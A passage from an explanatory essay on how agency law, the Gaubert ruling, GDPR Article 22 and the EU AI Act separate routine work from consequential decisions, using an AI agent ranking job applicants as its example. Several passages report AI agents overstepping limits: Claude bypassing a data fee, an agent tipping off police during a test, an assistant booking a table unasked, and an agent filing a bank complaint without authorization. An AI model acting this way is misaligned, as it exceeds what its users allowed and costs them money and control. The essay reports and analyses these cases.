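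The October report makes the separation less clear, because a milder form of the same persistence appeared in work that was not a cyberattack. Claude bypassed a fee to get data for the researcher with the statistics project. The Philadelphia tip also falls between the two settings, since Anthropic was running a test, but the task was harmless, the website was real and the police had not agreed to any of it. A deployer has little reason to expect break-ins from an agent doing routine work, but should expect it to try to bypass a restriction occasionally, particularly when it cannot finish the job any other way.

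## How the law has drawn the same line

When an AI agent books a table nobody asked for, its user has to decide whether the booking was part of the agent's job. Courts have long settled similar disputes about people who act for others. Several fields of law also try to separate mechanical acts from those that involve judgment.

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for a job and asks an AI agent to rank them to save time. A recruiter reads the top 20 and chooses whom to interview, and nobody reads the other 280. The company still regards the ranking as clerical work, because a person makes every hiring decision.

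### What a representative may assume

Agency law covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as an employee who buys supplies for a firm. Lawyers call the representative the agent and the person who gives the instructions the principal. US courts often rely on the American Law Institute's summary of this law, *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006).

A representative may do what the principal has asked for, explicitly or by implication, and anything "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Lawyers call the unstated part implied authority. Its limits depend on how the representative understands the principal's words and aims at the time. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* explains that this understanding must be reasonable and must rest on something the principal said or did.

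Open Casebook illustrates the rule with a request to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't have to authorise the use of a half-inch socket, and the request clearly doesn't cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering the necessary parts falls in between. A mechanic could reasonably order standard brake pads, but should probably call first if the parts cost more than the car is worth.

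This approach suits open instructions because nobody has to list every permitted step. The authorization contracts in the experiments listed forbidden actions in advance, whereas under agency law the limits follow from the purpose of the job. Agency law also separates authority from access, so an assistant who still has a calendar password from an earlier job has no authority to use it to cancel appointments.

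The rule can be applied to a recent complaint about Instinct, a personal AI assistant. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) cites a *Forbes* report that the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. Finding a free table doesn't require booking one, so a human assistant would probably have lacked authority to book, unless Yeh usually expected a booking after such requests.

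But the rule assumes a representative who can form a reasonable belief about what someone wants. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and software is not legally a person. A court could still ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood, and that may be a good standard for judging an AI agent's action afterwards. The standard doesn't help the agent understand the request before it acts, and the agents in AuthorizationBench were hardly more careful when harm was possible.

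In the recruitment case, the company asked for a ranking, so the ranking is authorised. Opening the CVs and converting them to a readable format are incidental to it. Sending rejection emails to the bottom 280 applicants is not, because the agent can produce the ranking without contacting anybody. Agency law therefore helps to separate the task from overreach, but the distinction is based on what the company wanted. The effect on applicants matters only indirectly, because the more serious a step is, the less reasonable it is to assume permission for it.

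### Daily operations can involve judgment

People injured by a careless federal employee can often sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act makes an exception for "discretionary functions", which keeps courts from second-guessing government policy in negligence suits. Judges must therefore decide which official acts involve policy judgment.

According to a filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that "operational" activities fell outside the exception. Other appeals courts had rejected that limit, including the Ninth Circuit, which had once used a similar distinction between planning and operations.

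The US Supreme Court rejected the distinction between planning and operational decisions in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). A shareholder in an insolvent savings and loan association, a type of bank, claimed that federal regulators had been negligent in supervising its managers and in its daily operations. The Court held that the discretionary function exception can cover operational decisions too. It reasoned that running a bank day to day regularly requires judging which of several permissible courses is wisest.

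The Court didn't protect every choice an official makes at work. It gave driving as a counterexample, which the Ninth Circuit repeated in *O'Toole v. U.S.* (2002). A driver uses discretion constantly, but an official who causes an accident by driving carelessly has not made a decision grounded in policy. So a court has to ask whether the official had a choice and whether that choice was grounded in policy.

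*Gaubert* is a warning to deployers who do the planning themselves and delegate the execution, as most Claude Code users do, because a step labeled "operational" may still require judgment. Lipsky's study of front-line workers supports the same conclusion.

The decision would not govern a private company's recruitment, but its reasoning can be tested on a federal agency that ranks applicants in the same way. If the agency's rules award two points for each year of experience, adding up the points involves no choice. If the agency asks for "the strongest candidates", the AI agent has to choose how far a good degree makes up for less experience. Applying that choice to all 300 applications in a minute doesn't make it mechanical. It is harder to say whether it is also a policy choice. *Gaubert* concerned human officials, and a court would first have to decide whether a model's choice counts as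 the government exercising judgment.

The *Gaubert* test can help a deployer decide whether work is routine, but not whether it is consequential. A careless driver can kill someone without making any policy decision. The test also serves a different purpose. A finding of policy judgment shields the government from a lawsuit, whereas a deployer looks for judgment in order to send the decision to a person.

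### When a score becomes the decision

European data protection law places more weight on a decision's effects. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects the person.

The word "solely" seems to give companies an easy way to avoid Article 22. If a person signs off on the software's recommendation, the decision is no longer purely automated. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a group of barristers, describes the "solely" qualification as a long-standing concern.

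The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and passes the score to lenders. Although lenders decided whether to grant loans, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

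Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, read the judgment to mean that a preparatory step can itself count as an automated decision. The court focused on which step settled the outcome rather than on the order of the steps. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so individuals don't have to invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes. Exceptions exist, and the law firm Michalsons reports that the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption covered this kind of scoring.

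In the recruitment case, the 280 unread applicants have a strong argument that the ranking was the decision, because no recruiter judged any of them. The company could reply that a recruiter chose to read only 20 applications, but that choice was only about how much to read. Missing out on a job interview could well count as a significant effect too.

The answer might change if the recruiter read all 300 applications and often interviewed people the agent had ranked low. The answer is much less clear if the recruiter read everything but nearly always followed the ranking. The employer's records would look the same whether the agent was good at predicting the recruiter's own judgment or the recruiter was approving its list out of habit.

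SCHUFA concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and the court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Extending the judgment to an employer's own AI agent is reasonable, but the judgment doesn't settle whether it applies there. The lesson for deployers is that a preparatory task can become consequential because of how people later use the result, even if the agent's work stays the same.

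### The AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act comes closest to writing the division between routine and consequential work into law. It lists uses that count as high-risk, including the recruitment and selection of workers, and imposes extra duties on the systems intended for them. Article 6(3) then exempts a system on the list if it is meant only to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
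- improve the result of work a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The wording of the list is mostly about the form of the task. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, say that authorities should read the exemptions narrowly and in light of whether the system materially influences the outcome. The draft works through many examples from recruitment:

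| Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Organising details from CVs in a searchable database | Scoring or ranking candidates |
| Checking a professional licence against an official register | Sorting applicants into low, medium and high risk after background checks |
| Scheduling interviews | Scoring answers to decide who gets an interview |
| Writing a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen | Writing one and choosing the qualifications too |

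A manager would probably call both versions in the last row "writing a job description", but in the second, the system also decides what applicants must have to be considered.

Under this draft, the company's ranking agent is high-risk, regardless of how much time the company hopes to save. In an almost identical example, a tool produces a list, such as the top five candidates, which recruiters are free to override. The Commission classifies that tool as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. A provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, can't avoid this classification just by requiring a person to take part. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

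The ranking would also fail because it profiles applicants by evaluating their suitability. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, however narrow its task. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely performance at work. Sorting applications by date of arrival does not evaluate the applicants, so it is not profiling.

The guidelines also cover small steps that together influence a decision. Suppose the company uses one agent to extract details from CVs, another to compare them with the job description and a third to schedule interviews. If their joint output materially influences who gets the job, the Commission would assess them as a single system, and it specifically mentions agentic systems as a case where this applies. A procedural part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed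 into the assessment. This is sounder than judging each tool call alone, though someone still has to notice that the parts form one system.

### A purpose fixed before the agent starts work

The provider decides whether an exemption applies and must document that assessment before putting the system on the market. The assessment must describe the system's intended purpose, why it falls within a listed use, which exemption applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

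Writing down why a task is harmless is good practice, and deployers could also do it for work the Act doesn't cover. But this duty suits software with a fixed function better than an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language. For example, a recruiter can turn an exempt filing assistant into a ranking system by typing "now put the best ones first".

Under the draft, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The draft also covers deployers, who may take on the provider's duties if they change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It doesn't explain whether a single typed request could count as such a change. The Commission is preparing separate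 guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

None of this has been tested in practice, because the high-risk rules for recruitment do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The regulation simplified registration for exempt systems but still requires it, along with the documented assessment. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

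The guidelines may also change. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The same ranking under four rules

A change in how the recruiter works alters the result under only one of the four rules:

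| Rule | What it mainly examines | Recruiter reads the top 20 | Recruiter reads all 300 and often departs from the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency law** | What the company wanted | Ranking authorised | Ranking authorised |
| ***Gaubert*, if a federal agency were hiring** | The kind of choice involved | Depends on how the agency set the criteria | Depends on how the agency set the criteria |
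| **GDPR Article 22** | How far the outcome depends on the output | Probably an automated decision | Probably not |
| **AI Act Article 6(3)** | The system's intended task and its influence on decisions | High-risk | High-risk |

A deployer can apply the AI Act's test before the agent starts, which makes planning easier, but the test can treat a carefully supervised ranking of job candidates the same as an unsupervised one. Article 22 of the GDPR distinguishes between the two, but an employer can't be fully sure how it applies until it knows how recruiters behave. An organisation writing its own rule could use both tests, classifying each task by its purpose at the start and later checking how often people depart from the agent's output.

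### What courts have yet to decide

The closest ongoing dispute concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Workday's AI tools had unlawfully screened people out (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). The ruling does not establish that the allegation is true. If it is, the software rejected applicants at a stage that an employer might have described as routine sorting.

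The Workday case is about discrimination by screening software, so it may not settle what an AI agent is allowed to do under a vague instruction. Vogel, who runs EqualAI, an organisation that promotes AI governance, argues that nobody has settled what authorization means when software acts. Banks have recently found personal agents working inside customers' online accounts, and one agent, without authorization, called a bank to file a complaint. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said the bank would not let in outside agents it had not vetted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly. A customer's permission may let an agent act on the customer's behalf without obliging the bank to deal with it.

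Vogel reports that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, so an employer sued there over the 280 unread applications could not simply blame the agent. The court would still have to decide whether the ranking broke any law, and how to divide responsibility between the employer and the company that supplied the agent.
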